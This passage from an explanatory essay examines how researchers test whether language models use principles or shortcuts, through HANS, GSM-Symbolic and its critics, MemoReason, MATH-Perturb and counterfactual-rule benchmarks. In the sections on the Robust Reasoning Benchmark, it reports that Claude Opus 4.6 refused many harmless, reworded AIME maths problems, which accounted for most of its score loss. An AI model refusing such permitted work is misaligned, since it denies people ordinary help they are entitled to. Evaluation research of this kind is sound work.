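Suppose any solver slips on 5% of items. On a diagnostic item, a solver using the principle answers correctly with probability 0.95, while one using the shortcut answers correctly only by slipping, with probability 0.05. One correct answer therefore favours the principle by 0.95/0.05 = 19 to 1. If slips are independent, *k* correct and *m* wrong answers give a ratio of 19^(*k* − *m*), so three correct answers and no wrong ones give 6,859 to 1. Someone who initially thought the shortcut a thousand times more likely would now favour the principle by about seven to one.

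Both solvers answer correctly with probability 0.95 on a number such as 36, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A thousand correct answers to such items would not change the odds.

The ratio compares the principle with a particular rival. If the rival is a solver who tosses a coin, each correct answer multiplies the ratio by only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and ten in a row bring it to about 613. The same ten answers give no evidence for the principle over the memorised table if they all involve two-digit numbers.

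Diagnostic items also provide less evidence than the formula suggests when they closely resemble each other. If a teacher corrects a pupil on 13, 16 and 19, the pupil may conclude that the shortcut works except in the teens. He will then answer all three correctly but still get 46 wrong.

### HANS, an early diagnostic test for language models

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) applied this logic to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by understanding the sentences, or by assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words. That assumption gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but doesn't imply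 the hypothesis.

Their test set, HANS, targets three such shortcuts, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise implies anything made of its words, in any order.
- **Subsequence:** the premise implies any unbroken stretch of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not imply "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise implies any complete grammatical unit within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply "The artist slept".

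The researchers had a reason to suspect these three shortcuts. MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs on which they trained their models, had 2,158 examples that supported the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradicted it, so the shortcut was right 89% of the time when it applied. About half of the contradicting examples had a negation only in the premise, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut about the word "not".

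HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong one in the other half. McCoy and colleagues also tried to remove other explanations for success or failure. They left out pairs such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", because a model could reject the second sentence for being absurd. They used only verbs that had appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the test required.

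Four models were tested on HANS, including BERT, then a leading language model, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test. All four were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

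HANS was also hard for online workers, who scored 76% on a sample, against 97% for three linguists. But the workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so the shortcuts probably didn't cause their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples in the style of HANS. Nearly all the scores became very good, except for those of one model that had no information about word order. To find out whether the models had merely learned the templates, they retrained BERT again with some types of sentence left out. It did well on some of these, such as sentences that begin with "certainly" or "probably", but it scored 0% on passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis. Its training had included many passive sentences that did not imply the hypothesis, so it may have replaced one shortcut with another by learning that passives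 never do.

A good score on a diagnostic test is weaker evidence when the system has been trained on items of the same form. This affects any use of HANS today, because its items have been online since 2019 and a newer model may have been trained on them.

### Six designs and what each rules out

HANS works because its designers guessed the shortcuts in advance. Testers often don't know which shortcut a system might be using, so they also use designs that rule out a class of rival explanations at once. The divisibility task can illustrate each of these designs.

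| Design | Example | What success counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the surface | Ask about 61 as well as 16: same digits, same answer | Reliance on digit order or remembered wording | Any rule, right or wrong, that ignores those features |
| Change one relevant feature | Replace 36 with 46 | Answering from resemblance to the original item | A table that contains both numbers |
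| Change the rule | Ask whether "13" in base 9 is divisible by 3 | Habits that fit only base 10 | Separate practice in base 9 |
| Use unseen cases | Ask about a twenty-digit number | A stored table of answers | Short rules that happen to agree on the chosen cases |
| Ask for the principle, then its application | Ask for the test for divisibility by 3, then ask about 57 | Ignorance of the principle, or inability to apply it | A memorised statement that plays no part in the answer |
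| Inspect the process | Check whether the solver added 5 and 7 | Looking up the answer | Written steps that do not reflect what produced it |

Changing the rule can show that an apparent principle is a narrower recipe. In base 9, "13" means 9 + 3, or twelve, which is divisible by 3 even though its digits add up to 4. A pupil who learned to test for divisibility by 3 by adding digits, without knowing why that works, will get this wrong, while one who knows the reason can work out the new test. A two-digit number in base 9 equals 9*a* + *b*, and 9*a* is always divisible by 3, so the number is divisible by 3 only if it ends in 0, 3 or 6.

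In base 9, the old shortcut "ends in 3, 6 or 9" now gives the right answer for every number that does not end in 0. Testers who change a rule therefore have to check again which rival explanations the new items exclude.

Surface changes have a different problem. They can add work of their own. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that when a model fails a problem with new numbers, the error may be in its logic or just in its arithmetic. They keep the numbers and answers of AIME problems and change only the text, in 13 reversible ways. One change reverses the order of the words, another inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, and another interleaves two problems.

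This removes the difficulty with arithmetic, but in many of the variants a model must first decode the text. Golikov and colleagues include the decoding instructions in the prompt, but a model can still make mistakes following them. Claude Opus 4.6 also refused many of the altered prompts, and refusals lower a model's accuracy without being evidence about its mathematical ability.

Asking for the principle separately helps show which step of the reasoning failed. If a model fails the falling-block problem but succeeds when told to use conservation of energy, it probably had trouble selecting the principle, not mapping or deriving.

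### Measures

The simplest measure is the **accuracy drop**, the score on the original items minus the score on the changed ones. If a model solves 80 of 100 original problems and 74 of their variants, the drop is six percentage points. The model may have failed the variants of six problems it had solved, or it may have failed 16 such variants and solved 10 whose originals it had failed. In the second case, its answers depend on the wording much more than they would in the first, though the drop is the same. The drop could also be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about six points for two separate sets of 100 problems at these scores.

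The **rate of correct change** is the share of pairs in which the system gets both items right, measured on pairs whose correct answers differ, such as 36 and 46. It is needed because a system can be stable for bad reasons. A system that always answers "no" loses no accuracy when only the surface changes, but its rate of correct change is zero.

The strictest measure is the **share of problems with all variants correct**. If a model is right on 90% of variants and its errors are independent, it will get all ten variants of a problem right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. A model that always solves nine problems in ten, however they are worded, and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its share with all variants correct is 90% too. For a model that averages 90%, a share near 35% therefore means that the errors are scattered across problems, as they would be if the model made occasional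 slips or if certain wordings misled it, and not that the model understands only 35% of the problems.

### Why no finite test is conclusive

A perfect result on every measure still covers only the items tested. Suppose a system correctly answers a yes-or-no question about each of the 90 two-digit numbers. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ (about 10²⁷¹) possible sets of answers for the 900 three-digit numbers, and only one is entirely correct.

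The best-known philosophical version of this problem comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it. In Kripke's example, you have never dealt with numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If the sceptic is right, you should have answered 5.

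Every sum you have ever done fits both addition and quus. Recalling the general instruction you learned at school doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way. Practising with larger numbers doesn't help either, because the sceptic can move the point where quus departs from addition beyond any numbers you can add.

Kripke's sceptic allows you complete knowledge of your own mind and past behaviour, and asks what fact makes it true that you meant addition. A tester asks the more modest question of which rule best predicts a system's answers on the cases that matter, but she has less evidence because she usually sees only the answers.

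Ned Block made a related argument about machines in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines that programmers have listed every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after every reply. The machine would converse sensibly on any subject for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. On his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

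To show that this fits how people already judge intelligence, Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. The man copies each one's moves against the other, so his play looks brilliant until someone learns how he does it.

Philosophers have disputed Block's conclusion. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that nobody needs to have written the conversations by hand. An automatic tool could convert a program that models a human mind into a table, as programmers already convert slow programs into faster equivalents. In that case, he argues, we could not rule out that the table is as intelligent as the original program.

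Testers don't have to settle this dispute. A memorised table of divisibility answers is unreliable beyond its last entry, even if a perfect mathematician compiled it. Testers need some reason to think that the system they are testing is not relying on a table or a quus-like rule, and they can look for one in three places.

#### Limits on storage

Block estimated that his machine would need about 10¹⁵ sensible sentences for each of 100 turns, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He said this did not matter because he was attacking a definition of intelligence and needed only a logically possible counterexample. McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot disagree because they think Turing was proposing a test for the actual world, where no such machine can exist.

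Copeland and Proudfoot's point is the relevant one for testing. In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Hector Levesque (2009) makes a similar case with a much simpler task than conversation, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. He argues that even this behaviour is too complex to produce without the appropriate mental qualities. There are 10²⁰⁰ possible lists of such numbers, so no book could contain all the answers. A shorter book could store the sums of smaller numbers and explain how to combine them, but anyone who followed those instructions would be adding.

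The same calculation works for divisibility. A table showing whether each twenty-digit number is divisible by 3 needs 9 × 10¹⁹ yes-or-no entries. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, too few by a factor of more than five million. If the model correctly classifies a few dozen randomly chosen twenty-digit numbers, half of them multiples of 3, it is almost certainly not using a complete table.

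Another weakness of Block's machine is that its programmers must know the maximum length of the conversation in advance. Block answered that people can't converse for ever either, because they die. That is a fair defence of his argument, but a tester can still exploit the weakness by choosing the length of her items after the developers have finished training the system.

#### Simplicity

Storage limits do not rule out quus, because it takes only one more line to write down than addition. But no observation suggests a break at 57 rather than at 58 or 5,000, so a tester has reason to prefer addition. McDermott reports that Dowe and Hájek proposed building a related preference into the Turing test by requiring the program to be of reasonable size.

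Kripke rejected simplicity as an answer to his sceptic. Simplicity helps someone who lacks some of the facts choose between hypotheses, but his sceptic has granted all the facts and asks which of them settles the matter. A tester does lack facts, so simplicity is more useful to her.

However, the principle is not always the simplest rule. Checking whether a number ends in 3, 6 or 9 requires looking at one digit, while summing its digits requires looking at all of them. The overlap shortcut in HANS is much simpler than English grammar. Preferring simple rules is therefore a reasonable way to rule out quus but a poor way to rule out shortcuts, which only diagnostic items can expose.

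#### Evidence about mechanism

If Block is right that internal processing matters, it makes sense to examine it directly. Someone who could see that a program adds the digits, with no lookup table and no special case for large numbers, would have good reason to trust it on numbers nobody has tried. Nwadike and colleagues propose two criteria for judging the written steps of language models, validity (whether each step follows) and faithfulness (whether the steps reflect what produced the answer).

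Knowing how a system works would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic. Real machines have finite memory and sometimes break down, so someone still has to say which of their outputs count as errors. In practice, though, even a basic fact about a system's design can settle a question that would otherwise take many test items. One of the four models in the HANS study received no information about word order, so it could not distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge", whatever its score on other sentences.

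BERT also scored 0% on these pairs, although it had access to word order and earlier work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, but that its training examples were not enough for it to learn how to use that information for inference.

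## Do models still succeed when only the surface of a problem changes?

Researchers can change the surface of a problem to test a model without first guessing which shortcut it might use. School mathematics suits this design because a program can vary the names and numbers in a problem and calculate each new answer.

To produce many versions, the tester turns a fixed problem into a template. She replaces the names and numbers with variables, lists the values each variable may take, and writes a formula for the answer. One GSM8K problem is about the toys that Sophie gets out for her nephew. If she has *x* blocks, *y* stuffed animals and *z* stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to *t*, the tube contains *t* − *x* − *y* − *z* balls. The template also needs conditions, for example that the answer is a positive whole number. A simplified form of the problem gives these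 versions:

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings her total to 62 toys. How many balls are in the tube? | 14 |
| Renamed | Omar has 31 marbles, 8 toy cars and 9 puzzles. He buys a box of toy soldiers, which brings his total to 62 toys. How many soldiers are in the box? | 14 |
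| Renumbered | Sophie has 40 blocks, 25 stuffed animals and 35 stacking rings. The tube brings her total to 200 toys. How many balls are in it? | 100 |
| Irrelevant clause | The original, plus: "5 of the blocks are slightly smaller than the others." | 14 |

A solver who has learned that such clauses usually call for a subtraction will count 26 blocks in the last version and answer 19.

### GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp

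The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They gave these 5,000 problems to 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Each prompt included eight solved examples before the problem.

Most of the models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88% to 82.1%, and Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1%. GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between sets that each contained one version of every problem. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst.

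The researchers also added clauses that do affect the answer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills above $10, so the same call costs $18. On problems with two such additions, Phi-3.5-mini scored 44.8% and o1-preview scored 94%.

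The largest drops came from GSM-NoOp, a set of problems with clauses that seem relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18% for Phi-3-mini. Some models did no better when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

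Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably reproducing steps from their training data and could not truly reason logically. Critics have since questioned both the size of the performance drops and this explanation for them.

### Criticisms of GSM-Symbolic

One objection is that the new problems contain harder arithmetic. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts 2025) points out that the published template for the toy problem allows totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so it can never produce the original, which has a total of 62 and an answer of 14. The paper measured how often two models made mistakes in additions of different lengths, and used this to estimate how often each would get all three sums in the problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers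 and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That gap of 4.5 points is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For Llama3-8B, the gap was only 0.8 points. Because the estimate covers a single template, it shows that arithmetic could explain much of a drop, but doesn't establish its actual share.

Chance could also explain the drops. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88 out of 100 on the originals, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. Its score of 82.1% on the new versions falls within that interval. Mirzadeh and colleagues originally found nearly all the drops significant, using a test that treats the score on the 100 originals as exact. In a later version of their paper, they accept that the drops are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, though they doubt that extensive statistical testing adds much. Most models scored lower on the new versions,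 but this could also happen by chance because they all faced the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, most models' scores would drop together.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the original models. They modelled the probability *p* of a correct answer as

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* · variant + *u*

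where *variant* is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version, and *u* is a separate term for each template, because some problems are harder than others in every version. A negative *b* means that the new versions are harder for the model. It differed significantly from zero for only eight of the 20 models, even before any correction for testing so many.

They then added a term for the size of the numbers, which they measured by summing the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the text. The original toy problem scores 5.1 and the renumbered version above scores 6.8. Across the test, the numbers in the variants were larger than those in the originals. With this term included, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight.

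The cause of the drop seemed to vary by model. When phi-2 wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, its drop was no longer significant, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. Gemma-2b's drop also stopped being significant when the solved examples in the prompt began by listing the known quantities. Długosz and colleagues suspect that this model was losing track of which number belonged to which object. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

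These diagnoses are tentative. A drop that is significant with one prompt but not with another may be about the same size in both cases. A non-significant result also does not mean that there was no drop, because a test with only 100 originals can easily miss a difference of a few points. The reanalysis weakens the claim that models in general failed this test, but it does not show that the other 12 passed.

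A comparison with people would also have helped. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the results of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only names change, but offered no data on schoolchildren. People also miscopy numbers and forget to carry, and some might wrongly subtract the small kiwis.

#### Was the extra clause really irrelevant?

A reader may reasonably assume that a detail about small kiwis is in a problem for a reason. Another GSM-NoOp problem lists the prices of loaves and muffins, and the solver must find how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer leaves out the donation, but a careful reader could think the question is about the loaves and muffins that remain after it.

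*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new clauses. With these, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged each clause and rated only 117 as truly irrelevant. With those 117, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and no loss was distinguishable from zero. The experimenters used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so progress since then cannot explain its better result.

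But the filter may have been too strict. It kept a 15% discount on purchases of 50 or more, which plainly doesn't apply to a smaller order, but removed "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which most careful readers would also ignore if the question were about today's price. Selecting clauses that one language model rates as clearly irrelevant may also favour clauses that other language models handle well. When Claude Opus rated the same clauses, the two models' ratings agreed only modestly (0.32 after correcting for chance), and one model kept 36% of the clauses while the other kept 12%. The losses were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. It would be better to decide which clauses are fair by having people solve the problems.

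### Four causes of a drop

A lower score on changed problems can have at least four causes, and each calls for a different control.

| Cause | What happens | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Lost recall | The model can no longer draw on what it remembers about the original | Compare familiar with invented content, keeping the steps and difficulty the same |
| Added difficulty | The new version needs harder sums or more steps | Match the numbers, provide a calculator, and give both versions to people |
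| Odd wording | The model misreads the problem | Have it restore the plain text first, and score that separately |
| Reliance on a shortcut | The model applies a habit that worked on the original | Predict the wrong answer the habit would give, and count how often it occurs |

A drop in accuracy can have several causes at once. Changing the numbers in a problem means a model can't rely on a memorized answer, but it may also require longer calculations, so the drop alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Newer benchmarks control for some of these causes better than GSM-Symbolic did.

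#### Lost recall

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) extended the template method to whole documents. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each document by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept these versions coherent. Events had to stay in the same order, and related numbers had to add up, as when an article mentions 14 casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and the 15 people who checked them had to correct almost half of the question-answer pairs.

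All nine models in the study did worse on the invented documents. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, they lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, and each loss was statistically significant. Over all questions, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which raised its error rate by about 80%, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

Other questions kept the same answer in both versions, such as whether one event came before another. If strange names made the documents harder to read, accuracy on these questions should fall too. It fell significantly for only three of the nine models, which makes reading difficulty a less likely explanation for the main result. The comparison is not exact, because the two groups contain different questions.

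Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the models were ignoring the document and giving the real-world answer. Among the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented documents, only 1.0% to 3.2% matched the real-world answer. Familiar facts seem to have helped the models on the real documents without often misleading them on the invented ones. For example, a model that saw an event's date in training may find that date more quickly in a long text.

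Six of the nine models also did significantly worse on questions that only required finding a new answer stated in the text. Part of the help they lost was therefore with reading, and the study does not separate this from help with reasoning.

Training a model to reason in writing did not close the gap between real and invented documents. A version of the open model OLMo 3 trained to write a chain of thought scored 15 points higher on real documents than a version without that training, but only 12.6 points higher on invented ones, so the gap grew slightly. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the details, accuracy fell as the share of invented details rose to about half, then partly recovered as it rose further. A text that pairs real names with false facts may be harder than one in which everything is invented, because it contradicts what the model learned in training.

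LINGOLY-TOO (2025) removes familiarity in another way. Its problems come from linguistics olympiads, in which students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. A simple puzzle might give the Swahili words *ninasoma* ("I am reading"), *unasoma* ("you are reading") and *ninalala* ("I am sleeping"), and ask for "you are sleeping". The prefix changes from *ni-* to *u-*, so the answer is *unalala*. But a model that has learned Swahili can answer without using the examples.

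To prevent this, the designers consistently swap the letters of the language. The examples might become *tetipugi*, *otipugi* and *tetiriri*, and the answer *otiriri*. The reasoning is the same, but knowledge of Swahili no longer helps. Models scored lower on the disguised problems, which suggests that knowledge of the languages had raised their original scores. However, the swaps also produce letter sequences that models have rarely seen, and because models read text in chunks of several letters, this could also make the problems harder.

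#### Odd wording

Golikov and colleagues applied 13 text changes to AIME problems, and some models' scores fell sharply. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among the open models, Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer.

The losses depended a lot on the kind of change. All the models did fairly well when the researchers swapped words for others and explained the swaps in the prompt. The open models did much worse when a change split words into separate letters. When the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems and Qwen3 solved 16%. When the text ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. The mathematics was the same in both cases, so these failures reflect difficulty with reading letters in a grid more than difficulty with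 solving competition problems.

Some models also kept writing without reaching an answer. Nemotron-7B produced an average of 27,000 tokens (words or word fragments) on problems written around the edge of a rectangle and solved none of them. Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit as wrong.

To remove decoding from the test, they also gave models several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models were less accurate on that problem when others came before it. A model that decodes a scrambled problem correctly may therefore still solve it less well because it has already written so much. In some of these models, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers (roughly, the weight given to each part of the text) went to the earlier problems. This is consistent with distraction but doesn't prove that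 it caused the errors.

#### Added difficulty or a misapplied method

Most of the changes described so far leave the solution method intact. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also includes small changes after which the original method no longer works. Twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark in two ways. The simple version can still be solved with the original method, while the hard version has nearly the same text but needs a different method. The answer changes in both, so a model cannot succeed by repeating the original answer.

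In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The solver must find the probability that the three sit next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and ten ways to choose three in adjacent seats, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a particular order, and the solver must find the probability that the second presenter sits next to the first and the third sits next to the second. This requires three adjacent seats with the second presenter in the middle. When the three sit together, the second presenter is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

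Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the modified problem wrong in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of the failures, it reduced the new condition to the old one and gave 1/12, the answer the old method produces.

Of the 18 models, o1-mini scored highest on the original problems, at 94.3%. Changing the numbers in the simple versions did not lower its score, which was 95.0%, but it scored only 78.5% on the hard versions. GPT-4o scored 67.0% on the originals, 62.0% on the simple versions and 39.4% on the hard ones. These are older models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between the two kinds of change is still useful.

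The hard versions are deliberately more difficult and also unsuited to the old method, so either could explain o1-mini's 16-point loss on them. To separate these causes, Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions that no longer applied. The rest were ordinary failures, such as algebra mistakes or missed cases. These percentages are rough because so few errors were inspected.

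They also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt, which helped nearly all the models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it helped the larger models solve some problems they had failed but led them to fail others they had solved, and most models gained less than five points overall. The models often could not tell when the worked solution only seemed to fit the new problem, and it misled them.

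### What a pass shows

A model that scores equally well on every version is stable under the changes the tester tried, but a solver that uses a template as general as the tester's would be just as stable. For example, a solver might have learned that when a problem ends with a total, it should subtract every listed amount from that total. This rule gives the right answer to all 50 versions of the toy problem, as long as they differ only in names and numbers.

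Training on a test's own variations can produce a similar result. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems generated from templates with one extra relevant clause. The model became slightly better at other problems of this type but worse at problems with two extra clauses. GSM-Symbolic's templates have been public since 2024, so newer models' scores on them warrant the same caution as scores on HANS.

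A tester can check whether a solver understands the situation or is applying a general template by pairing a change that should not affect the answer with a similar one that should. In the toy problem, adding "5 of the blocks are slightly smaller than the others" leaves the answer at 14, but adding "5 of the blocks are missing" means Sophie has only 26 blocks, so the answer becomes 19. A solver who always subtracts the number in such a sentence from the blocks gets the first version wrong, and one who has learned to ignore these sentences gets the second wrong. To get both right reliably, a solver has to work out what each sentence means for the number of toys.

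## Can models follow rules that are new or that contradict what they have learned?

Memorised sums still help a solver when a tester changes the names in a word problem, but they hinder her when the tester changes the rules of arithmetic. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 9, the units add up to nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also adds up to nine, which gives 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, because the base-9 numbers 27 and 62 are 25 and 56, and their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written as 100 in base 9.

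Researchers call a familiar task with a changed rule a counterfactual task. It is a stronger test than changing only surface details because memory and the principle lead to different answers. Wrong answers also show where the solver went wrong. A solver who answers 89 is still working in base 10, while one who answers 80 knows that 7 + 2 makes "10" in base 9 but has forgotten to carry. Testers have to choose the sums carefully, because about a quarter of all sums of two two-digit numbers, such as 21 + 34 = 55, look the same in both bases and so can't show which base the solver used.

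### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on 11 pairs of tasks that follow this plan. A model might fail the changed version only because it ignored or misread the new condition, so each pair came with a comprehension check, an easier question that also depends on the condition. For base 9, the check asked for the next whole number, such as 20 after 18. The table shows some results for GPT-4 with a prompt to think step by step.

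| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Usual score | Changed score | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Working out a program's output | Lists start at item 0 | Lists start at item 1 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether premises imply a conclusion | Premises mostly fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Giving the coordinates of three objects | Usual compass directions | North and south swapped | 98% | 71% | 100% |
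| Drawing an object with code | Upright | Upside down | 86% | 51% | 99% |

GPT-4 usually understood the new condition but could not reliably work under it. However, the checks of understanding are much easier than the tasks, so a model that passes them may still fail a task through an ordinary slip, such as forgetting to carry when adding in base 9.

The results for other bases are harder to explain as slips. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but 57% in base 11. When it had to answer without intermediate steps, it scored 82% in base 8 and 23% in base 9. Carrying works the same way in both, and adding in base 8 is hardly easier, so a solver who relied only on the general principle of place value would score about the same in both. The gap suggests that GPT-4 relied partly on having seen base 8 more often.

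GPT-4 did more than recite, however. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score in base 9 rose to 88%, and the gap to base 10 shrank from 60 points to less than 12. There are more than 5,000 ways to add two two-digit numbers in base 9, so the examples could not have supplied the answers, and GPT-4 must have been using some procedure that covers many sums. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. Models that did better on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the changed ones.

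Models can also solve some of the changed tasks by converting them back into familiar ones. If a logic problem has the same premises as a familiar problem, but with "headphones" in place of "dogs", a model can swap "dogs" back in and solve the familiar problem. This may be why the logic scores fell so little. All four models are now several generations old, so these scores don't show how current models perform.

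### Invented rules and long rule books

A tester can also write a new rule and put it in the prompt, instead of altering a familiar one. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) supplies 125 such rules with ten questions each. A rule of the simplest kind might define *a* ◇ *b* as 3*a* − *b* if *a* is larger than *b*, and *a* + *b* otherwise. Then 5 ◇ 2 is 13 and 2 ◇ 5 is 7. The researchers adapted many of the rules from textbooks and puzzle websites, changing them enough that a model could not simply recall the answers.

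| Category | What the prompt supplies | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | A new mathematical symbol | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| Logic | New logical rules and concepts | 52.4% | 63.2% |
| Cipher | A procedure for encrypting or decrypting text | 42.8% | 82.8% |
| Puzzle | The rules of a puzzle or number game | 16.8% | 36.8% |
| Counterfactual | The facts of a fictional world | 92.0% | 92.8% |
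| All | | 58.0% | 72.9% |

o1-preview had the highest overall score of the models tested on KOR-Bench. It gained most on ciphers, which require a solver to keep track of a long procedure. Both models did well with new symbols and badly with new puzzles, although the rules were new in both cases. The puzzles often require a long search for a solution, which would be hard under familiar rules too. KOR-Bench has no matching set of questions with familiar rules, so we can't tell from its scores how much harder the new rules make the questions.

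The counterfactual questions come closer to doing so, because each has an answer that would be right in real life but is wrong in the story. o1-preview got only 7.2% of these questions wrong. It gave the real-life answer to 5.2% of them, so most of its errors came from what it had learned about the real world.

People often give models long documents with many rules, only some of which apply. RuleArena (2024) tests whether models can find and apply the relevant rules for airline baggage fees, NBA player trades, and US taxes. If a bag is both too heavy and too large, for example, the model must determine whether the airline adds the two surcharges or charges only the higher one. Models at the time often overlooked a rule or confused it with a similar one, and they also made arithmetic mistakes after choosing the right rules. A wrong total can therefore come from a failure to select, map or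 derive.

### New problems for finite automata

Two studies from 2026 test more recent models. Both keep the basic rules of a domain fixed and vary how familiar the problems are.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked models to design finite automata. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time. It has a fixed number of states, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of *a*'s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Each *a* switches between them, and each *b* leaves the state unchanged.

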